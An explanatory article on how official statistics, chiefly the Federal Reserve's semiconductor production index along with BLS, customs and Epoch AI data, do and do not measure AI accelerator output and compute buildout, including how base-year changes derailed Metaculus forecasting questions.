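# Official industrial statistics as measures of AI hardware production and compute buildout

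## What has to be counted, and how official statistics are made

Official industrial statistics are the figures that government agencies publish each month, quarter or year on what an economy produces, sells, trades, builds and consumes. Their designers mostly had older industries in mind, such as steel, cars and power. AI is now large enough to show up in several of these series, and people who forecast AI progress have started using them to track the supply of AI accelerators and the compute buildout. AI accelerators are the chips that train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. The compute buildout is the addition of working AI computing capacity in data centres. The standard classifications of industries and goods have no category that closely matches either, so forecasters usually have to use a proxy, a series that stands in for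 a quantity nobody measures directly.

Forecasters are interested in hardware because it is an input to AI progress. A laboratory with more accelerators can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users. That is the reasoning behind *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates AI chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Most of its 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell. An official series would be a useful check on such estimates because it comes out on a schedule, anyone can download it, and it does not depend on what an AI company chooses to announce.

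### From design to data centre

An Nvidia accelerator begins as a design in California. Nvidia is fabless, meaning it designs and sells chips but has other firms manufacture them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists those firms. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make the wafers, discs of silicon that each yield dozens of accelerator dies (the bare processor chips). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory, which for an accelerator is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that sit beside the processor in one package. TSMC joins the processor and memory using a process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the final products. The finished server crosses at least one border, and its buyer installs it in a data centre, connects power and cooling, and switches it on.

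| Step | Typical firm and country | Statistic that could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, United States | Research spending, employment |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | Industrial production, chip sales |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Production and exports of memory chips |
| Packaging | TSMC, Taiwan | Industrial production, exports of integrated circuits |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai or Wistron, in Taiwan or Mexico | Production and exports of computers |
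| Shipment | Server maker to a US buyer | Customs records of imports |
| Installation | Cloud company, United States | Business investment, construction spending |
| Operation | Cloud company, United States | Electricity sales |

AI hardware's share of what these statistics count varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and of its HBM (by value) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Even a perfect monthly count of advanced wafers would therefore mostly measure chips made for other purposes, while a count of HBM would closely track accelerators. If AI designers doubled their wafer use from that level and all other use stayed constant, total advanced wafer output would rise by about 12 percent.

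Timing also affects the count. On the same estimates, the logic die dates from roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging from roughly 8 weeks before. An accelerator that ships at the end of December therefore belongs to early September in a statistic of wafer production and to early November in a statistic of packaging. The lag also depends on when a wafer is counted. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its later quarterly figures puts the logic lag at 10 weeks because it counts wafers on completion. One chip can easily appear in Taiwan's production figures for the third quarter, its export figures for the fourth, and American investment figures for the following year.

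A production statistic would also include chips that have been made but are still in inventory, while a sales statistic would not. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, of which $8.8 billion was finished goods. Reuters reported that about 700,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators were in stock at the end of 2025.

Adding up countries' exports can also double-count components. Korean HBM goes to Taiwan for packaging, and a Taiwanese module may go to Mexico for assembly before the server enters the United States. The sum of the three countries' exports then includes the memory three times, at a higher price each time. The place of sale also does not show where a chip ends up. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 (the year to January 2026) estimates that 76 percent of the company's data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable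 to end customers in the United States and Europe.

### Units, dollars, operations and megawatts

A forecaster who asks how many AI chips there are may want the number of units, their dollar value, the operations per second they can perform, or the megawatts they draw. Each can be a yearly addition or an installed stock.

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that an Nvidia H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ. To estimate power, the database multiplies the number of chips by their thermal design power, which is roughly the most a chip can draw for a sustained period. A whole data centre draws about twice that, because it also has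 to power servers, networking and cooling.

A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose that one company sells all the world's accelerators and none of them ever wears out.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators sold | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Price of each | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Sales | $2 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
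| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| H100-equivalents added | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| H100-equivalents in stock at year-end | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Chip power added | 70 MW | 70 MW | 100 MW |

In Year 2 a shortage doubles the price, so sales double even though units stay flat. In Year 3 a new model does twice the work at the same price, so the computing capacity added doubles while sales stay flat. Power rises by less than half. The stock of computing capacity doubles in both years, although additions in Year 2 are the same as in Year 1. Someone with only the sales series would place the boom in Year 2 instead of Year 3.

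Statisticians have a tool for this problem, which is to separate price from quantity. A nominal series is in current money. A real series is what remains after they remove price change, by dividing the nominal series by a price index, the deflator:

real output = nominal output ÷ (deflator ÷ 100)

With Year 1 as the base year, the year in which the index equals 100, the deflator for Year 2 is 200. Real output is therefore $4 billion ÷ 2, or $2 billion, which correctly shows no change from Year 1. Real output in Year 3 depends on how the statisticians treat the new model. If they treat it as the same product, the deflator stays at 200 and real output stays at $2 billion. If they treat it as twice the product for the same money, the price of a given amount of computing has halved, so the deflator falls back to 100 and real output is $4 billion. The two figures differ only in how the price index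 handles quality, which matters for chips because they improve with every generation.

Even a perfect series of real sales would not show how many chips are installed. Epoch AI tries to count chips when they are delivered, but they may not start running in a data centre until later. It does not explicitly adjust for retired chips, arguing that recent shipments make up most of the total while growth is this fast. That seems reasonable for now, but would become less so if growth slowed.

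### How an agency arrives at a figure

An official figure starts from a survey or an administrative record. In a survey, the agency asks businesses what they made, sold or spent. Administrative records, such as tax returns and customs declarations, exist for some other purpose. Many statistics combine the two. The Census Bureau's *A History of the Economic Census and Disclosure Avoidance* describes how the bureau supplements its own questionnaires with federal tax data, records from other agencies and data from commercial brokers.

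Sometimes the agency infers output from other data. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production Explanatory Notes* describe how the US central bank compiles its monthly index of factory, mine and utility output. For industries that make up 44 percent of the index, its staff infer production from the hours that production workers put in. For most of the rest, they have data on physical products. For a few industries, including semiconductors, they divide estimated nominal output by a price index.

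The next step is classification, and AI hardware fits the existing categories badly. American, Canadian and Mexican agencies sort businesses using the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). According to the Office of Management and Budget, NAICS assigns establishments, meaning individual business locations, to industries by what they do. The Census Bureau's definition of *NAICS 334413*, semiconductor manufacturing, puts microprocessors and memory chips in the same industry as diodes and solar cells, so the industry total would not show an accelerator factory separately. Surveys also lag behind revisions to NAICS, which officials make every five years. The Census Bureau plans to move most of its business surveys from the 2017 edition to the 2022 edition by the end of 2027, by which time another revision is due.

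Fabless companies fit even less well. Bayard, Byrne and Smith (2013), in *The Scope of U.S. Factoryless Manufacturing*, reported that the Census Bureau classified such firms under wholesale trade. They expected the agencies to move these firms into manufacturing from 2017, causing a large jump in the data. The government then withdrew the proposal, as Production Machining's *Factoryless Goods Producer Classification Proposal Withdrawn* records, which pleased manufacturers who had objected to "phantom" factories. Under the practice that the 2013 paper describes, US chip-manufacturing statistics leave out most of the $215.9 billion of revenue that Nvidia reported for fiscal 2026. This is a coverage gap, meaning that a statistic omits part of the quantity of interest, and it affects the largest seller of the product being measured.

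Traded goods have their own classification, the Harmonized System (HS). HS codes are standard across countries to six digits, and each country can add more. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the difficulties of using these codes to measure trade in AI hardware. The six-digit code 8542.31 mixes AI chips with other integrated circuits. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but imports under it are far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply, plausibly because the GPUs arrive inside servers or on graphics cards, which have their own codes. Countries also classify the same goods differently. In July 2025 the United States and Taiwan each recorded about $13 billion of trade with the other under three codes for servers, boards and parts. The United States recorded most of it under 8471.50 (processing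 units), while Taiwan recorded more under the other two. Adding the three codes together removes some of the disagreement, but the total still includes non-AI goods.

Estimates of AI trade depend heavily on which products are counted. The World Trade Organization's list of about 100 AI-related product lines made up roughly 15 percent of world goods trade in the first half of 2025, while the three codes that de Soyres and his co-authors prefer made up roughly 2 percent. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Waugh (2026) used a language model to sort ten-digit US codes and found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two because it covers only one country's imports. Any headline figure for "AI trade" needs to be reported with the list of codes it covers.

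Confidentiality rules also limit what is published, especially where there are few producers. US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish figures that would identify a respondent's data. The bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* describes how it complies. Staff may replace a number in a table with a "D" and blank out other cells so that nobody can recover it by subtraction, leaving the higher-level totals intact. Or they may multiply each firm's data by a small random factor, a method known as noise infusion. The Commerce Department, the bureau's parent, has since banned noise infusion, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data*, a post by a former Census economist. Under the policy, agencies should prefer coarser categories and may suppress figures as a last resort. The economist expects less published detail as a result, though he concedes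 that agencies might decide to release more exact figures instead. A separate figure for accelerators, which only a handful of companies make, is the kind of detail that could be lost.

For monthly series, the agency then removes regular yearly patterns, such as those caused by holiday shutdowns or pre-Christmas production. The Federal Reserve makes this seasonal adjustment with X-13, a standard program that estimates the pattern from past data. AI hardware may not follow the same seasonal pattern as consumer electronics. Nvidia says in its annual report that stronger second-half revenue is typical of its desktop gaming products, and warns that past seasonality may not repeat. When an industry's product mix changes quickly, an outdated estimate of the seasonal pattern may account for part of an apparent surge or slump in the adjusted series.

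The Federal Reserve publishes its first estimate around the 15th of the following month, when it has about 78 percent of the source data (by value added), and estimates the rest. It can revise the figure in each of the next five months, by the end of which it has 98 percent of the data. Over 1987–2025, the monthly growth rate of the total index changed by 0.24 percentage points on average between the first and fourth estimates, and the fourth estimate showed the same direction of change as the first in about 85 percent of cases. Revisions to a single industry can be much larger, because errors in different industries partly cancel out in the total.

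A benchmark revision is larger. The agency recalculates past figures to fit fuller data, such as an annual survey or the five-yearly economic census, and growth over whole years can change. The Federal Reserve published one on November 24, 2025. A change of base year can look more dramatic, but it matters less because it rescales the figures without changing growth. In the invented example, real output with the quality adjustment is 100, 100 and 200 over the three years when Year 1 is the base, and 50, 50 and 100 when Year 3 is. Output doubles between Year 2 and Year 3 in both tables, but someone who takes the Year 2 figure from the old table and the Year 3 figure from the new one will find no growth. Taking both figures from the same vintage, the series as it stood on a given publication date, avoids this error.

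### Government figures and trade-association figures

Some of the most familiar chip statistics come from industry rather than governments. For example, the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, announces world chip sales each month, using data that chip companies supply to World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry organisation. Newspapers often quote these figures as they would an unemployment rate. A statistical agency can usually compel businesses to answer and has a duty to explain its methods publicly. An industry association relies on companies that choose to take part, decides for itself what to release, and often sells the detail to subscribers. Its figures may still be better, because the participants know their own products and can use categories that a national classification lacks.

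An official index can also rest partly on a private count, because the Federal Reserve gets its data on physical products from trade associations as well as government agencies. For some steps in making an accelerator, forecasters use neither official statistics nor trade association counts. Epoch AI bases its figures for the size of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, on statements by Micron, which sells HBM. For CoWoS capacity, which TSMC does not disclose, it relies on industry analysts and the trade press.

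## The Federal Reserve's index of US semiconductor production

The Federal Reserve publishes its industrial production index each month in a release called G.17. One component series covers American output of semiconductors and other electronic components (NAICS code 3344). The series is free to download and adjusted for price changes, so it is a natural first place to look for a measure of chip supply. According to FRED's *Industrial Production* (2026), a page in the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, the series stood at 175.2 in January 2026, with 2017 as 100, up from 166.2 in September 2025. American plants in the group were therefore producing 75 percent more than in 2017. The series doesn't measure chips alone, because the group also includes circuit boards, capacitors and connectors.

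### How the Federal Reserve builds the index

The whole index combines roughly 300 detailed series. *Measuring the industrial sector at the Federal Reserve Board* (Decker, 2026) describes three parts of each series: a monthly indicator of production, a correction factor that keeps the indicator in line with more complete annual data, and a seasonal factor.

Since the late 1990s, the Federal Reserve has estimated the dollar value of US chip production and divided it by a price index. A simple count can work for steel or bricks, but it would work badly for chips because a million microcontrollers for washing machines are not the same output as a million server processors. According to the Federal Reserve's *History of the Industrial Production Index*, staff obtain prices and shipments for many distinct products from private market-research firms. These data often cover worldwide shipments,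 so staff estimate US production from them using either trade data or annual data on what is produced in the country. Decker lists the Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, the trade body for makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and materials, among the current sources.

The price index is a Fisher index, which allows for changes in the mix of products. For both last month's and this month's basket of chips, it divides the cost at this month's prices by the cost at last month's prices. The change in the index is the square root of the two ratios multiplied together. Suppose that American plants make 10 processors at $100 each and 100 memory chips at $10 each. The next month, the price of memory chips doubles to $20 and the plants make only 50 of them, while processor output and prices stay the same. The old basket now costs $3,000 instead of $2,000, a ratio of 1.50, and the new basket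 costs $2,000 instead of $1,500, a ratio of 1.33. The index rises by about 41 percent, because the square root of 1.50 × 1.33 is about 1.41. Nominal output is $2,000 in both months, so real output falls by about 29 percent.

The monthly indicator determines only how output moves within a year. According to the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production Methodology*, the trend from one year to the next comes from an annual index. To calculate it, the Federal Reserve adds the industry's value added and cost of materials, both supplied by the Census Bureau, to get nominal gross output, then divides by an annual price index. If output grew by 10 percent in a year according to the indicator and 14 percent according to the annual data, the factor that corrects the indicator has to rise by about 3.6 percent over that year. For months after the latest annual data, staff project the factor forward.

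The index has relied on that projection for most of the AI boom. Until November 2026, its latest manufacturing data were from the 2022 Economic Census, according to a Federal Reserve performance evaluation (2026), so growth from 2023 onward depended on the monthly indicator and a projected factor. The November 2026 revision added annual data for 2023 and 2024, but the figures for 2025 and 2026 still depend on a projection.

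Finally, the Federal Reserve combines the detailed series, weighting each by value added (gross output minus the cost of materials). This avoids counting a chip twice, once when it leaves the chip plant and again as part of a computer. An industry that accounts for 5 percent of total value added and grows by 10 percent adds 0.5 percentage points to the index's growth. Within the chip industry, the weights of different kinds of chip depend on staff estimates of the US share of world production, which draw on SEMI's data.

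### Release dates and revisions

The semiconductor series follows the same timetable as the total index, with a first estimate in the middle of the following month and then five monthly revisions. Some of its source data are quarterly, however, and can take longer to arrive. The Federal Reserve receives quarterly data in time for the fifth estimate of a quarter's first month, the fourth estimate of its second month and the third estimate of its last month. For January, February and March, these estimates are all published in the mid-June release. A forecaster who uses the January figure in February may therefore be using an estimate that lacks source data the Federal Reserve won't incorporate until June.

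Publication can also be delayed. After the government shutdown of 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) issued its October and November estimates together on December 23, and warned of "unusual patterns of data availability and revision timing" for those months.

Annual revisions change the figures more. The table shows growth in NAICS 3344 before and after the revision of November 24, 2025, which incorporated data from the 2022 census. The revised rates come from the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025), and the earlier rates are the revised rates minus the published revisions. Each rate is the percentage change from the fourth quarter of the previous year.

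| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 9.5 | −0.5 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| After the revision | 8.9 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Difference (percentage points) | −0.6 | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.9 | +0.5 |

The revision changed the 2021 figure from a small fall to a small rise. Growth in 2023 had been faster than in 2022, but the revised rate for 2023 was only half that for 2022. The average revision, ignoring sign, was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for total industrial production over the same years. Because the errors partly cancelled out, cumulative growth over the five years changed only from about 30 percent to about 34 percent, and the old vintage would have been nearly as good for measuring the long-run trend.

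The neighbouring series for computers and peripheral equipment, which would include American-made servers, was much less accurate. The Federal Reserve revised its 2022 growth from a rise of 8.2 percent to a fall of 2.7 percent. One reason to expect large errors is that the Census Bureau ended its monthly and quarterly product surveys in 2011. Since 2014 the Federal Reserve has inferred server production from the share of capacity that plants report using, combined with estimates of their capital and of prices.

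The Federal Reserve had scheduled its annual revision for November 24, 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US October Industrial Output Falls 0.4%* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom. The revision moved the base year from 2017 to 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) reports that business equipment output grew 4½ percent between December 2022 and October 2026. That is less than half the previous estimate, which would have badly misled anyone who took it as a sign of an equipment boom in American factories. Business equipment includes computers, along with aircraft, vehicles and machinery.

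The new annual data come from the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older Census Bureau surveys. The bureau withheld more of its manufacturing estimates for 2023 than it usually had under the old survey, to protect individual companies or because the estimates fell below its standards. It withheld fewer for 2024. For both years, it published no survey results on shipments of individual products and instead extended the 2022 product shares in an experimental dataset. The Federal Reserve filled the gaps with its own estimates where necessary, so the benchmark revision, which normally replaces estimates with hard data, rests partly on estimates.

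### How to price a better chip

For chips, the choice of price index can matter more than the sales data. If an industry's revenue stays flat for three years and statisticians estimate that its quality-adjusted prices fell by 5 percent a year, measured real output grows by 17 percent over the period. If they estimate that prices fell by 40 percent a year, it more than quadruples.

One way to measure the fall in chip prices is a matched-model index, which compares the price of the same product in successive periods. This works well when old chips get cheaper as better ones arrive. Suppose a processor sells for $1,000 and its maker then launches one that is twice as fast, also for $1,000. If the old chip's price drops to $500, the matched-model index falls. If the maker keeps the old chip at $1,000 until withdrawing it, the index doesn't move, even though the cost of a given amount of computing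 has halved.

The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in the 2010s that the official producer price index greatly understated the fall in microprocessor prices, because Intel, the dominant maker, had largely stopped cutting the list prices of its older models. They preferred a hedonic index, which uses statistical estimates of how price depends on performance to work out what a chip of constant quality would have cost, and theirs fell much faster. A hedonic index has problems too. Someone has to decide which measure of performance buyers care about, and list prices can miss the discounts that large customers negotiate. But their central criticism seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, since a matched-model index cannot register an improvement that never affects the price of an existing product.

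The Federal Reserve builds its own price index for semiconductors, as it does for computer storage devices and pharmaceuticals. It once published a hedonic index for microprocessors, but its *Other Data* page gives December 2015 as the latest release. It now uses a simpler method for microprocessors and the two main kinds of memory chip. Staff calculate a price per transistor by dividing world sales, as reported by the Semiconductor Industry Association, by their own estimate of the number of transistors on the chips sold. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2024) introduced this method for data from 2018 onward, a year after staff had adopted it for other logic chips, the category that would presumably include AI accelerators. The Federal Reserve justifies the method on the grounds that transistor counts reliably indicate a chip's technical capability.

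This choice has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose that staff estimate the nominal US output of some kind of chip as a share *s* of world sales *V*, and that the chips sold worldwide contain *T* transistors. Then:

real US output = (*s* × *V*) ÷ (*V* ÷ *T*) = *s* × *T*

To the extent that sales cancel out in the staff's calculation, the monthly indicator estimates how many transistors American plants make, and a shortage that doubled chip prices would not inflate it. This is an advantage over any series measured in dollars.

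Transistor counts are still an imperfect measure of computing capacity. In the earlier example of a single accelerator seller, the Year 3 model does twice the work of its predecessor at the same $40,000 price. If it has only 50 percent more transistors, the price per transistor falls by a third and real output rises from $2 billion to $3 billion, while the number of H100-equivalents added doubles. Accelerator designers can achieve this kind of gain with circuits specialised for low-precision arithmetic, so a transistor count could understate growth in AI computing capacity even if accelerators were the only chips in the index.

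The producer price index for the semiconductor industry, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles from the prices that domestic producers receive, rose about 19 percent between January and May 2026, from 61.6 to 73.1. The FRED Blog's *AI investment and semiconductor prices* (2026) suggests plausible reasons why prices rose so long after the AI boom began, but doesn't test them. Companies building data centres spend first on land, buildings, power and cooling, and buy the electronics later. Some chip makers were also still working through excess stocks from the pandemic years, which would have held prices down. Demand from data centres has since spread beyond the most advanced processors to a wider range of chips, including memory, whose price rose steeply in 2026.

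Nominal data can lead forecasters to mistake higher prices for higher production. An American chip maker whose dollar sales rose by 19 percent between January and May 2026 may have shipped no more chips than before. The Federal Reserve's index should be less prone to this error because it uses its own price measure.

### Why the Bureau of Labor Statistics finds much less growth

BLS publishes a separate annual measure of real output for the same industry group, and it has been very different from the Federal Reserve's index in recent years. The table combines the annual averages in FRED's *Industrial Production* (2026) with the BLS output series in FRED's *Real Sectoral Output for Manufacturing* (2025) and the BLS price series in FRED's *Sectoral Output Price Deflator for Manufacturing* (2026). All of the series equal 100 in 2017.

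| Series | Vintage | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, real output | June 2026 | 120.6 | 130.7 | 135.4 | 144.4 | +19.8% |
| BLS, real output | April 2025 | 118.0 | 124.1 | 123.9 | 124.4 | +5.4% |
| BLS, output deflator | June 2026 | 94.1 | 97.4 | 97.7 | 99.2 | +5.4% |

The industry grew every year according to the Federal Reserve's figures, but BLS figures show that it stopped growing after 2022, just as demand for AI chips began to rise sharply.

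Part of the gap could come from definitions. The Federal Reserve measures gross output, which is everything that plants in the industry produce. BLS measures sectoral output, which leaves out goods that pass between establishments within the industry, such as a wafer that one plant sends to another for finishing. This exclusion lowers measured growth only if such shipments become a larger share of gross output. If they were 10 percent in 2021, they would have had to reach about 21 percent by 2024 to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

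Deflators are a better candidate for explaining the disagreement. According to the BLS deflator, the industry's prices rose by 5.4 percent between 2021 and 2024. Combined with BLS output figures, that implies nominal growth of about 11 percent. For the same nominal growth to match the Federal Reserve's 19.8 percent increase in output, prices would have had to fall by about 7 percent. The whole disagreement could therefore be about whether quality-adjusted prices rose by 1.8 percent a year or fell by 2.5 percent a year. A fall is more plausible, given how much chips improved over those years.

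This calculation is rough because it pairs a BLS output series from April 2025 with a deflator from June 2026, and because the agencies may have started from different nominal data. The Federal Reserve's figures for 2023 and 2024 also predate its November 2026 revision, so the gap may have changed since. The 2026 price jump could widen it further if the BLS deflator follows the BLS producer price index while the Federal Reserve's price per transistor moves differently.

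Agreement between official series is weaker evidence of accuracy when one agency uses another's data. According to the Federal Reserve, BLS uses the Fed's G.17 production indexes to estimate manufacturing productivity, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses them to estimate investment in computers. An error in G.17 can therefore reappear in another agency's figures and be mistaken for independent confirmation.

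### American plants and Taiwanese accelerators

The index's largest coverage gap, which better price data would not fix, is production abroad. The index measures production at establishments in the United States, whoever owns them, so it includes chips that a Taiwanese company makes in Arizona. It excludes chips made in Taiwan, even those of American companies, and most AI accelerators come from TSMC's plants there.

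The index mostly reflects chips other than AI accelerators. According to the Federal Reserve's history of the index, much American production of computers and communications equipment had moved abroad by 2014. Semiconductors, particularly microprocessors, were the only one of the three high-technology groups that still had a large domestic presence. In 2025 the index for NAICS 3344 averaged 165.0, 14 percent higher than in 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, the market for HBM, which goes almost entirely into accelerators, nearly doubled in dollar terms over the same year. World accelerator supply could double or halve with little effect on the index, unless it changed what American plants were making.

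G.17 doesn't cover Nvidia's own American operations either. Statisticians call a fabless company such as Nvidia a factoryless goods producer, and the classification that Bayard and colleagues described puts its establishments in wholesale trade, which is outside G.17's scope. The withdrawn proposal to move such companies into manufacturing would have counted Nvidia's revenue as manufacturing output, so chip-industry totals would have followed the AI boom much more closely. The totals would also have become a poor guide to how many chips the country can physically make, because most of the added value would have come from design and pricing power. Neither classification gives a count of accelerators, but the proposed one would have been more useful for forecasting compute, and the existing one is better for questions about domestic supply.

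The index covers the fabrication of some accelerators because it takes place in the United States. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC announced that TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, had produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. How much this work adds depends on whether one measures its value or the number of transistors.

The effect is small when measured by value, because the plant produces wafers, not finished accelerators. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose TSMC charges $18,000 for a wafer that yields 60 usable dies, and each die goes into an accelerator that Nvidia sells for $30,000. The plant's gross output is then $300 per accelerator, or 1 percent of the final price. The American figure excludes Nvidia's margin, the HBM and any packaging done in Taiwan. If output is measured in transistors instead, the die counts in full, as long as the staff's estimate of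 the US share of world production reflects the new plant's output.

The annual benchmark combines the two measures, which may be mismatched. The Census Bureau's nominal figure for a contract manufacturer reflects what it charges for wafers, whereas the Federal Reserve's price per transistor comes from world sales of finished chips. If Nvidia raises its prices and TSMC does not, the price index rises while the Arizona plant's revenue stays the same. Dividing revenue by the index would then show a fall in real output even though the plant is making as many wafers as before. The size of this error depends on how staff build the annual deflator, but it would grow with the share of American chip production done under contract.

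The annual data also have not had time to correct the monthly estimates. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production only in late 2024, the last year that the November 2026 revision covers. For 2025 and 2026, when Blackwell production started, the index relies on industry data and the staff's estimate of the American share.

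## Forecasting questions tied to the Federal Reserve's index

Forecasters have already tried to use the Federal Reserve's index as a measure of AI progress. Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit probability forecasts and earn points for accuracy, ran the tournament *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) from December 2020 to May 2023, with $50,000 in prizes. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned the forecasts (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Open Philanthropy's list of themes for the project includes hardware and supercomputing, and economic and financial impact. The chip index presumably belonged to one of these. It was an understandable choice because Epoch AI's database of AI chip sales did not yet exist.

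Metaculus' *What will the Federal Reserves' Industrial Production Index be for December 2026* (2020) specifies "semiconductors, printed circuit boards and related products" in the rest of its title. Metaculus used the same wording for April 2021, November 2021, December 2022 and January 2030. It later opened a second question about January 2030, *In January 2030, what will the Federal Reserves' Index be* (2021). The site combines everyone's forecasts into one probability distribution. The table gives the median and the range between the lower and upper quartiles.

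| Month to forecast | Question opened | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | December 14, 2020 | 199.7 | 197.3–202.5 | 65 | 198.8 |
| November 2021 | January 15, 2021 | 209.7 | 204.7–215.2 | 35 | Ambiguous |
| December 2026 | December 15, 2020 | 334.7 | 277.6–397.1 | 69 | Pending |
| January 2030 | January 14, 2021 | 420.1 | 301.5–546.1 | 41 | Pending |
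| January 2030, second question | December 30, 2021 | 590.5 | 408.9–819.1 | 9 | Pending |

### How a change of base year spoiled the questions

Forecasting on the April 2021 question closed in February 2021, and the median was within half a percent of the result. That result must come from the Federal Reserve's release of May 14, 2021, because no other release gave an April figure with 2012 as the base year. The Federal Reserve also announced in that release that in two weeks it would move the base year to 2017 and revise past growth.

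The Federal Reserve changed the index's base year from 2012 to 2017 on May 28. Production in 2017 was already well above its 2012 level, so setting 2017 equal to 100 made every later figure smaller. On June 15, in the first regular monthly release after the change, the Federal Reserve put output of semiconductors and other electronic components at 121.2 for April. The figure was lower because of the new base year, not because chip production had collapsed.

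This left the November 2021 question without a sensible answer. Its forecasters had expected a value between 185 and 235 and gave only a 0.6 percent probability to anything lower. On the new base, the industry's index averaged about 121 in 2021. If Metaculus had used the published number, it would have marked almost every forecast as badly wrong because of a change in units. It resolved the question as ambiguous on March 22, 2022, so no forecast counted. It marked the December 2022 question as resolved the same day, more than eight months before that December began.

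The change of base probably explains both decisions, though this is an inference from the dates and numbers. Two questions about total industrial production support it. *What will be the Industrial Production Index number for April 2021* (Metaculus, 2021) resolved at 106 on May 16, before the revision. The median forecast for the next month's version, *What will be the Industrial Production Index number for May 2021* (Stevens, 2021), was 107. Metaculus resolved that question as ambiguous on June 21, less than a week after the Federal Reserve published the May figure on the new base.

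Question writers could have foreseen this, because the Federal Reserve's recent base years, 2012, 2017 and 2022, are all years of the Economic Census. A question written in 2020 about 2026 or 2030 was almost certain to span at least one change of base year. A failed question also affects more than forecasters' scores, because an ambiguous question contributes nothing to an analysis of the tournament's accuracy. When Prieto did such an analysis in June 2023, only 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved unambiguously.

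### Converting the old forecasts

A change of base year on its own is easy to undo:

forecast with 2017 as 100 = forecast with 2012 as 100 ÷ (old index's 2017 average ÷ 100)

The April 2021 figures give an estimate of that average. If the revision had changed only the base, 198.8 on the old base and 121.2 on the new one would describe the same output, and the old index's 2017 average would have been 198.8 ÷ 1.212, or 164.0. The December 2026 median therefore converts to 334.7 ÷ 1.640, or about 204.

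The result is approximate because the revision also changed growth rates. The Federal Reserve added data from the 2017 Economic Census and the annual surveys for 2018 and 2019, and lowered the growth of total industrial production by 1 to 1½ percentage points a year from 2017 through 2019. As an illustration, if chip output had grown 25 percent between 2017 and April 2021 in the old vintage, instead of the 21.2 percent in the new one, the old index's 2017 average would have been 159.0 and the median would convert to about 210.

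Both conversions are defensible. Dividing by 1.640 preserves the growth that forecasters expected after April 2021, while dividing by the true 2017 average preserves the growth they expected since 2017, including some that the Federal Reserve later removed in revisions. The first is fairer to forecasters, since they were trying to predict the future. But it is flawed here because 121.2 is the figure for the whole industry group, NAICS 3344, and the series that matches the question's wording is slightly different.

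The Federal Reserve changed the base year again in November 2026, to 2022. With 2017 set to 100, the index for NAICS 3344 averaged 130.7 in 2022, so dividing values on the 2017 base by 1.307 roughly converts them to the new one.

| Forecast | 2012 = 100 | 2017 = 100 | 2022 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026, lower quartile | 278 | 169 | 130 |
| December 2026, median | 335 | 204 | 156 |
| December 2026, upper quartile | 397 | 242 | 185 |
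| January 2030, median | 420 | 256 | 196 |

The converted median for December 2026 looks close to correct. The series that matches the question's wording stood at 187.1 in February 2026 (2017 = 100), according to FRED. FRED has later data for the whole industry group, and on November 17 it showed that the group's output in October 2026 was 14.5 percent higher than a year earlier. If the question's series grew at the same rate, it rose from 176.7 in October 2025 to about 202 in October 2026. At that pace it would reach about 207 in December, less than 2 percent above the converted median.

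Comparing growth rates leads to a similar conclusion and requires no conversion between bases. The median of 334.7 was 68 percent above the April 2021 result. In figures published before the November 2026 revision, the industry group's output in October 2026 was about 62 percent above its 2021 average, with two months of growth still to come.

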